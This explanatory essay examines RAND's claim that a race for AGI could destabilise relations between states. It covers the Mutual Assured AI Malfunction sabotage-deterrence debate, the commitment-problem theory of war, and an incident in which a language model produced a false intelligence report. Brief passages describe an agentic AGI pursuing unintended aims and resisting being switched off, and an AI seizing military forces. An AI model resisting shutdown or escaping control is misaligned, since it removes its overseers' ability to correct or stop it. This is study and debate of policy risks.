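# Strategic instability on the path to AGI: RAND's fifth hard national security problem

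## Early 2025: the claim that racing for AGI could cause war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it. Some researchers who study war and deterrence worry that the attempt could damage relations between states, whether or not it succeeds. A government that expects a rival to reach AGI first, and expects never to catch up, might attack the rival's laboratories or data centres while it still can, or arm itself in ways that make war more likely.

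In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the US, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The fifth problem, which they called instability, was the worry that racing for AGI could cause war. On 25 March, Mitre presented the list to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, in testimony that draws on the paper and shares its title (Mitre, 2025). Both texts came out of a RAND initiative that began in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd do not claim to know whether or when AGI will arrive. They plan for it because a government that had assumed AGI would not arrive would be "intellectually bankrupt" if it did. RAND has since made the fifth problem a research area of its own, which its *Stability* page describes as a search for ways to prevent great-power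 conflict over advanced AI.

### The five problems

Mitre began with wonder weapons, decisive military capabilities that AGI might suddenly give its first owner. His example was a tool so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that the enemy could not strike back in cyberspace. He acknowledged in a June 2025 talk, summarised in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that no such weapon exists.

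The second problem is a systemic shift in power. As armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it could change basic terms of military competition, such as whether it is easier to hide or to find, and states that adapt well would gain influence over those that adapt badly. The third problem is that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides untrained people through the steps of making a weapon of mass destruction or virulent malware. The fourth problem is artificial entities with agency, meaning an AGI autonomous enough to count as an actor in world affairs. Such an AGI might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist being switched off.

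Instability differs from these in that it can begin before anyone has AGI. Mitre gave it five sentences, which can be laid out as a chain:

1. Leaders come to believe that AGI is feasible and that it rewards whoever gets there first.
2. States and companies race for it.
3. Each side misreads how far the other has got and what it means to do.
4. Arms build-ups or "preemptive strategies" follow, and the quest for superiority brings on the conflict it was supposed to deter.

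In the boldest part of the claim, Mitre told the senators that perceptions of AGI's feasibility and rewards "could become as critical as the technology itself". On this view, a state could start a war over AGI even if the technology does not work.

### Terms from deterrence theory

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states see little reason to attack, even in a crisis. The security dilemma is the standard account of how states can lose that stability even when none of them wants war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the term to mean that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened every country with a coast, a colony or seaborne trade, whatever Britain intended.

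In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller distinguishes preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, from pre-emptive attacks, which a state launches because it thinks its rival is about to strike. He adds that pre-emptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not. Mitre used the word "preemptive", but bombing a data centre to keep a rival from reaching AGI two years later would be preventive in Mueller's sense. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. A pre-emptive attack would become a possibility later, if a state thought its rival already had a wonder weapon and was about to use it.

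Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. A state can do this by hardening its data centres, hiding them, or building spares. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate. Mueller notes a problem with each. Denial works only if attacking is expensive, since a state that can attack for almost nothing has little reason not to try, even if it will probably fail, and some ways of attacking AI targets cost very little. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, so a state that expects its sabotage to stay secret has less to fear.

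The best-known form of deterrence by punishment is nuclear. A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, for instance from submarines that the attacker cannot find. When both sides have one, neither can escape destruction by striking first, so a crisis puts less pressure on either to act quickly. The attack in Mitre's cyber example would remove the victim's means of retaliating in cyberspace, but would not by itself affect the submarines. James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that AGI could give anyone much confidence in a disarming nuclear strike.

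### Testing the chain

Some people who advise leaders believe there is a prize for reaching AGI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The belief could also spread abruptly. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas argued that research might reach a point where a crash programme could greatly shorten the road to AGI, and that once states perceived this, their interest in openness and cooperation might shift rather suddenly.

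Part of Mitre's own testimony counts against this. In discussing systemic shifts, he cited the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. If so, a country can survive coming second, and desperate measures to avoid it make little sense. Mueller suggests that China's leaders may already think this way. They might let the Americans win the race, copy the results and expect to use them better, in which case wrecking American laboratories would be self-defeating. This doesn't refute Mitre, because his argument depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. But the Commission is an American advisory body, and Mitre offered the senators no evidence of what anyone in Beijing thinks.

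It is easier to show that companies are racing. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserve the right in their safety policies to relax safeguards if competitors do. He says outside testers now get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months.

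Whether states are racing depends on what one counts as a race. Panelists at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against treating US-China competition as simple or symmetric, and Mitre himself, writing with Colin Kahl in July 2025, distinguished five races between the two countries. It also matters whether the competitors are states or companies. The Washington Times (2025), in its report on the testimony, noted that companies may well reach AGI before any government does. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in the September volume, sees a danger in this because firms' timelines and incentives can diverge from those of their governments, so a crisis might start with a corporate misstep that no government chose.

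States can also talk themselves into a race by overlooking the possibility that neither side races. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if both Britain and Russia built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so Britain should build. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Arguments for an AGI race that compare only winning with losing make the same omission.

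The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent for misreading a rival. Fear of a German monopoly drove many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, but Germany had no serious bomb programme. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the physicist Leo Szilárd and the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, the Nazis considered sprinting for a bomb but decided against it, partly because they expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and partly because they lacked materials and manpower. The essay compares this with the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Both are good examples of a state racing a rival that was barely competing. They are weaker evidence for the rest of Mitre's chain, because the Manhattan Project took place during an existing war and the missile gap led to more missiles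 but not to war.

AI may be easier to misread than missiles, which can at least be counted. Kreps observes that progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders have trouble assessing it. Jervis thought the security dilemma eased when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is also hard to do with AI, whose civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same volume. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, allows that AGI's emergence could be "neither discrete nor observable", so the race might not even have a visible finishing line.

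Kreps draws a conclusion from this that conflicts with Mitre's view. If uncertainty makes rivals dangerous to each other, the danger is a long, unclear approach to AGI, and quick progress that others can observe might be safer than slow progress in secret. Her argument requires moderate transparency, enough for governments to follow benchmark results and the scale of training, and she concedes that a state betting on a temporary edge may refuse it. That is a large concession, since one would expect such bets in a race. Brundage holds the opposite view, that haste itself is the hazard. Still, Kreps is right that "racing" and "misreading" are separate causes, and the testimony conflates them.

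Jervis helps most with the last step, from alarm to arms or attack. He separates two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack. If it more than offsets it, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. The second is whether a side gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which determines whether a crisis turns into a war.

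In 1914 the armies of Europe believed that whoever moved first could break up the enemy's mobilisation and gain a permanent advantage, and each side knew the other believed this too. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, with horrendous loss of life. In the same crisis and under the same governments, the navies prepared to defend themselves, because everyone understood that submarines, mines and coastal guns made a naval assault hopeless. The armies rushed to attack not just because of the tension, but because they believed that attacking first would work.

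Mueller applies the same standard to AGI. For the race to cause a war, it must give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must also fail, meaning that leaders decide force is a good idea given what they expect to happen next. He notes that hostility between states has always been common but wars between them are rare, particularly in the past 80 years. Mitre identifies a motive but offers very little on why deterrence would fail.

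### One announcement, seen from the other side

Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. He raised this as a question for Washington, and as a threat to the present balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The same question applies at least as well to a rival government.

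Suppose the laboratory is American and the reader of the announcement is an official in Beijing. A million expert programmers could make software cheaper or search Chinese military networks for a way in, and the official couldn't tell from the announcement which to expect. Nor could the official easily check whether the claim was true. AI companies have strong reasons to talk up what they are building, because it brings in investment. Mueller lists this among the obstacles to reassuring rivals, and advises the leader in a race not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Dismissing a true claim might leave China's defences open, while believing a false one might lead to an expensive crash programme. The second mistake looks more prudent until American officials notice the programme and have to decide what it means. Jervis wrote that decision makers in general act on "the vulnerability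 they feel, which can differ from the actual situation".

For any of this to lead to an attack, the official's superiors would also have to conclude that striking now would stop the million programmers and that the United States would not make them regret it.

### How the problems interact

According to SMA's summary of his June talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem may make another worse. Wonder weapons and instability are the clearest example. If such a weapon is possible, a government has reason to get it first, and each step it takes gives its rival reason for alarm. Mitre's advice shows how hard this is to avoid. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre urged the government to understand the technology, to experiment with military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and to plan for contingencies such as China getting ahead. Each step is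 sensible for a state that might otherwise be unprepared. But to Beijing, a Pentagon search for wonder weapons, combined with plans for China taking the lead, looks like the start of a security dilemma. RAND's later *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race and finds that adding wonder weapons makes it less stable.

Easing one problem can worsen another in other pairs too. Kreps favours openly released models because outsiders can audit them, which might reassure a rival, but nonexperts who want to make a pathogen can download them too. Slowing down to make sure an AGI stays under control is attractive, but a rival might not slow down.

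### Gaps in the argument

Mitre attached no probability to any step and used "could" and "might" throughout, which is normal for testimony and perhaps for a list meant to start research. But a chain of four uncertain steps can be much less likely than any one of them, and readers cannot tell from the testimony whether he thought the danger was comparable to a war over Taiwan or far smaller. He also did not say who would attack whom. A country that is behind and afraid of being shut out for good has different reasons to strike, and different things to lose, than a leader determined to keep its monopoly.

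The nuclear arms race is the main historical evidence for this claim, but it can be read in two ways. Kreps attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, which included several near misses, to deep uncertainty between the superpowers. Yet the superpowers did not go to war with each other, and a large part of the usual explanation is that each had a secure second-strike capability. The testimony leaves open whether anything comparable would restrain AGI rivals. That March, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could.

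## March to September 2025: deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made their proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. They write about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so their argument concerns a later stage than Mitre's. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. A country that started one a few months before its rivals might end up with an enormous lead.

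Their premise is that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state whether the bid succeeds or fails. If the rival succeeds and keeps control, it could dominate everyone else, much as the conquistadors dominated the Aztecs. If it loses control, the AI could destroy bystanders too, so the rival's failure isn't good news as it would be in an ordinary arms race. A government that doubts its rival's competence therefore has as much reason to interfere as one that fears its rival's intentions. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not help much, since a state that believed the promise would still have to worry about an accident.

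They infer that states will sabotage such bids, and that a state expecting sabotage may not make one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff between states that could each still retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

### How the threat would work

The mildest step is espionage. Above it comes covert sabotage that spoils a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. At the top, a state threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), gives two reasons for climbing gradually. The target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker, who cannot be sure the milder methods will work, finds out whether it needs the harsher ones. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence,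 though Abecassis wrote for himself and not for MIRI as a whole.)

The argument that sabotage would work depends on how exposed AI development is at present. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

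On its own, this exposure could lead to panicked attacks as easily as restraint, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add conditions for stability. Rivals should tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They should learn to distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They should build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Later, inspections and chips that report their location could replace some spying.

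MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The other two are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means building up a country's own economic and military strength in AI, including its supply of chips. Nonproliferation conflicts slightly with MAIM because it requires laboratories to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, while MAIM works better if foreign spies can get in. A laboratory would need security strong enough to stop a terrorist group but weak enough to let in the Chinese or American intelligence services.

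### Prediction or recommendation

The paper forecasts that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, because they can and because they would be afraid not to. It also advises states to keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another and to manage the threat of sabotage through red lines, agreed steps and verification. Many readers had trouble separating the forecast from the advice. An appendix states that the paper does not advocate attacks, but its advice does call for states to be able to carry them out, as any deterrent threat requires.

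They are also inconsistent about whether the forecast has already come true. The paper describes MAIM as the default state of affairs, but their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says "we may soon enter" such a dynamic. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because export controls were the main thing any government had done by then to slow a rival's AI.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later put numbers on the forecast. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur and splits the argument into three claims:

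1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM occurs. The first two claims together have a probability of 42 percent, which leaves about 17 percent, a figure he doesn't spell out, for a world in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply a two in five chance that an effective Chinese attack would end in a standoff or worse.

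### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with MAD, and most of the early criticism took up the invitation. The two differ in these ways:

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence, before it has attacked anyone |
| Can others see the trigger? | Usually, since radar and satellites detect missile launches | Only in part, since the decisive work may happen inside a company's computers |
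| What the response does | Punishes the attacker by destroying its cities | Disables the project, and punishes only on the highest rungs |
| How fast the target recovers | Not in any period that matters to its leaders | Quickly if developers can restore a saved copy of the model, slowly if they must replace the chips |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made MAD stable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear red line and a strong mutual understanding of the rules, and mark the other three as uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid, and that MAIM is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than a nuclear standoff. They argue that MAIM depends neither on retaliation, because states act before the rival has the weapon, nor on identifying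 the saboteur, because a project that expects sabotage has reason to hold back whoever carries it out.

The reply successfully addresses several of the seven features. Some didn't fit MAIM well anyway. For instance, Wildeford and Delaney's point about attribution concerned attacks carried out by AI, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects.

But defenders who drop the analogy with MAD can no longer cite the long nuclear peace as a reason to expect MAIM to be peaceful. Under MAD, a secure second strike lets each side wait out a doubtful warning, while under MAIM a state that waits too long may lose the ability to act at all. Mazarr makes a similar point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which rested on neither side being able to strike first with success. Iran's nuclear programme is a less reassuring precedent.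 It was repeatedly sabotaged and eventually bombed, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Who is the aggressor?

RAND's first response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 13 March 2025), called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the coercive party is the state that seeks total dominance, since success could free it from nuclear deterrence and leave its rivals at its mercy. In their view, pursuing dominance through superintelligence can therefore count as an act of war, and sabotage can be a proportionate response. They accept that few people see it this way yet, but expect norms to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

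This shows that sabotage might be justified, but the threat is still coercive, because a threat meant to make a rival give something up is coercive even when it is fair. The threat can still be unilateral too, since Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty.

A harder problem is deciding when a bid for dominance has begun. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies plan to automate AI research, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. By their standard, China could treat American companies' published plans as preparation for an act of war, even if no one in Washington had decided to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also call the response preemption, as Mitre did, but most of it would be preventive by Mueller's definition and would therefore have a weaker legal basis.

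Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about who started it, the target might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in its 2018 nuclear posture review the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American position as evidence that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid to find out what would trigger a nuclear response. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it may also deter sabotage of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this in their reply, and it is probably the most serious gap there, because MAIM fails if states are too frightened to carry out the sabotage.

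### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work. Developers can rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both carried on, but more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small.

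Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM describe the targets as a few frontier data centres. The counts may differ because interrupting the most advanced training run might require hitting a few sites, while keeping a country from ever resuming would require hitting many.

Rehman and colleagues have a sharper objection, which would apply even if sabotage worked. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it has little reason to give in. Stopping early saves the money it would have spent, but continuing keeps some chance that the sabotage will fail, and by MAIM's own premise the prize is mastery of the world. Abecassis concludes that for the threat to outweigh that prize, it would probably have to include punishment beyond the AI project,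 which carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. They argue that protecting data centres takes money and time away from research. The rival can also learn from mild sabotage which methods alarm others most, and may move towards safer ones. If it presses on regardless, it has at least made its intentions plain. The first point is sound as long as AI depends on a few huge sites, and it is a fair answer to Wildeford and Delaney's list of countermeasures, most of which would be slow and expensive. But Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is also a retreat from the original claim that no power would dare to make the attempt. It defends MAIM only as a way to slow down a power that has dared, through repeated attacks between nuclear-armed states.

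### Red lines that nobody can see

A state that threatens sabotage has to say what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation fully autonomously. A state could get around this red line by salami slicing, advancing in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Abecassis thinks the line also comes too late, because once AI can do the research by itself, a decisive advantage may be very close. Setting an earlier line is difficult because AI's abilities improve together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, so a rival would have to object to nearly all progress.

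In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" still constrain them, and states can clarify an uncertain line by talking or, in the worst case, through a mild first attack. In support, Delaney notes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

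They are right about precision, and critics who treated a bright line as essential asked for too much. But the examples all involve things everyone can see, such as an aircraft or a blackout, and the only doubt is how the other side will respond. With AI research, the other side may not know that anything has happened.

Jason Ross Arnold pressed this point in August in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. Hendrycks edits the magazine, which is funded by his Center for AI Safety and published both the criticism and the reply. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because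 it came too fast to report or happened in one of many scattered laboratories. And spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing it, so the spying itself could raise tensions.

Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and be surprised by a Chinese superintelligence. Because the second mistake looks fatal and the first only dangerous, a frightened government will lean towards attacking. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to attack sooner. Rehman and colleagues had already warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

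Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and talks to improve visibility. They are right that states would misread each other without MAIM. But a government that has promised and prepared to attack on certain evidence is likely to do more damage when it misreads a rival than one that hasn't. Neither side has evidence on whether the added communication would make up for that.

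The second half is circular, as Abecassis had noticed in April. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But until inspections exist, a state can't see whether its rival has crossed the line, so it has no good way to tell when to act on the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states won't accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. That explains why a state might want inspections, but not how the first threat could work without them. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can watch. States would then have to give up some harmless uses of AI as well, and agree to much more restraint than MAIM requires.

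### Hardening as a provocation

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival hardens its AI projects and refuses to negotiate despite repeated warnings, it has confirmed its "belligerent intentions", and other states could then consider "sober next steps". But a government might bury its data centres either to break out to superintelligence undisturbed or to protect them from rivals that have threatened to blow them up. The two look alike from outside, which is the security dilemma again. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could reject MAIM altogether by hardening its sites, concealing its progress and threatening massive retaliation, though they call this risky. Several of the RAND critics have since come to regard protected AI systems as a source of stability: Mazarr in his later plan for restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy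 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

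## Mid-2025: whether fear of losing the race would lead to attack

Most of the argument over MAIM was about whether sabotage would work and whom it would deter. In mid-2025, researchers at RAND asked the more basic question of whether a government that feared losing the race would choose to attack at all. Political scientists already had a theory of why a state might attack a rival that is getting stronger.

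### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identified the commitment problem as one of the reasons they sometimes fight anyway. In a commitment problem, peace depends on a promise that one side will later have good reason to break. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed how a large, rapid shift in power can cause war this way even if neither side misjudges the other.

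An example with invented numbers shows how fear of losing the race could lead to attack. Suppose everything states A and B dispute is worth 1 in total, and each cares only about its long-run share. A would win a war today with probability 0.5, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. Once B has AGI, A's chance of winning falls to 0.2. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 to A and 0.7 to B, so any later deal that both accept gives A between 0.1 and 0.3. Even the best such deal is worse for A than the 0.4 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks now.

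Both sides would have preferred a permanent even split, and B would promise one today. But once B has AGI, it can get 0.7 by fighting, and nothing would force it to accept 0.5. A therefore attacks unless B can bind itself to that split. The example leaves out concessions B could make in the meantime. These may keep the peace if power shifts slowly, but a fast shift leaves little time to make them.

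Now suppose B can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which raises the harm to A from fighting to 0.6. Fighting now is worth −0.1 to A, which is worse than total defeat, so A waits. This result depends on valuing total defeat at zero. A government that expected B to lose control of its AI and get everyone killed might value waiting at less than −0.1.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the hope that AGI could itself help countries make binding commitments. That would solve A's problem only if the help came before B pulled ahead. Leaders might also refuse the help. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that national pride could make them reluctant to give up any sovereignty, even where coordination requires it.

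The theory poses a problem for advocates of an American race to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that their case assumes that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions hold, America's rivals have good reason to fight to stop the American effort.

### What would push leaders towards attack

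Real leaders don't know the numbers in the example and would have to estimate them. In a RAND working paper from May 2025, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out what would shape those estimates. They assumed rapid technical progress and examined its political effects. They later retitled the paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quoted its four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

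**The expected shift.** Karl Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which RAND published in July, lists four capabilities that AGI's advocates say it could give a state. Mueller repeats the list in the volume by Kreps and colleagues:

- military and cyber power against which other states cannot protect themselves
- defences that make the state invulnerable, particularly to a large nuclear strike
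- economic growth so fast that it transforms the distribution of power
- tools for manipulating and "reprogramming" a rival's political system

B's economic growth would lower A's chances too, but B would need time to turn it into armed forces, which leaves room for concessions. Perfect defences would be more alarming because they would also free B from the fear of retaliation.

Leaders may not believe any of this. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and power by applying it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes fail. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, similarly argues that armed forces adapt to each other under the pressure of war, so even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories.

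An attack that delays a rival by a few months may only make it angrier and more careful. Mazarr doubts that either country's intelligence on the other's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. There are also less drastic ways to catch up. CNAS advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. But it also recommends rehearsing an American intervention against a Chinese AGI effort, so at least some American analysts think prevention is worth planning for.

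Preventive attacks range from quiet hacking to missile strikes, and in the example the type of attack strongly affects whether attacking is worthwhile. Suppose A thinks a covert cyberattack on B's laboratories has one chance in ten of leading to the nuclear war in which A would lose 0.6. The expected loss is 0.06, so the attack is worthwhile if the resulting delay improves A's eventual deal by 0.1. RAND's researchers can therefore be right that war is unlikely while the proponents of MAIM are right that sabotage is likely. The two predictions conflict only if sabotage tends to escalate, and nobody has good evidence on how often it would.

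**Inevitability.** The example assumes that B will use its new strength to take as much as it can. If A's leaders think B would be content with an even split, they have little reason to attack. If they expect to fight B sooner or later, they will prefer to do it while A is still strong.

Burdette and Demelash find the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. A leader who doubts any of this has less reason to attack. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms across their three scenarios.

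They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The debate over MAIM usually cast China as the attacker, trying to stop an American breakthrough. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger might come afterwards, from an American government that had AGI and saw China catching up. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a country with AGI could set the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to work against its rivals' cyberdefences, and might want to attack before they had AGI too. The leading country would know what it stood to lose, whereas a country that was behind would have to guess how close its rival was to AGI and what success would mean.

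Import AI concludes that telling policymakers how powerful AGI could be might make them more willing to attack, but that not telling them seems crazy. The dangerous belief is that AGI will bring a decisive and lasting advantage. An honest briefing would include the reasons to doubt that, which makes the dilemma less severe.

### Wars that begin in other ways

In July 2025 Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak considered a wider range of dangers in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mueller's chapter in the September volume gives some grounds for the same optimism. He thinks an AI seizing military forces and starting a war by itself is unlikely in the near term, and avoidable. He also thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars start because someone decides to fight, not by accident.

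Few leaders seem eager to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that autocrats are especially unwilling to delegate such decisions, and that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, can order a nuclear launch. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that leaders will keep machines out of the decision. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating it, and they think a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar.

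AI could also mislead decision-makers. Rendall and colleagues warn that strength in AI is so hard to assess that two states could each expect to win. A secret cyberattack could have the same effect, since the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. Unlike the commitment problem, this danger depends on at least one side being wrong.

Something like it happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026).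 American forces came close to boarding the ship, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

Biddle overstates the danger in writing that the incident could have led to human extinction, since both governments would have had to make several more bad decisions between a boarding and a nuclear war. Mueller's point about deliberate decisions still holds, but it is less reassuring when the people deciding have false information. The mistake also had nothing to do with a race to AGI, since it required only an ordinary language model and a credulous chain of command.

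### Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

In the example, the prospect of nuclear retaliation made A wait. If AGI could remove that prospect, the case for war would return. In his chapter of the September volume, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon argues that AGI almost certainly could not. He deliberately uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that disarms a nuclear rival or a nearly perfect defence against its weapons.

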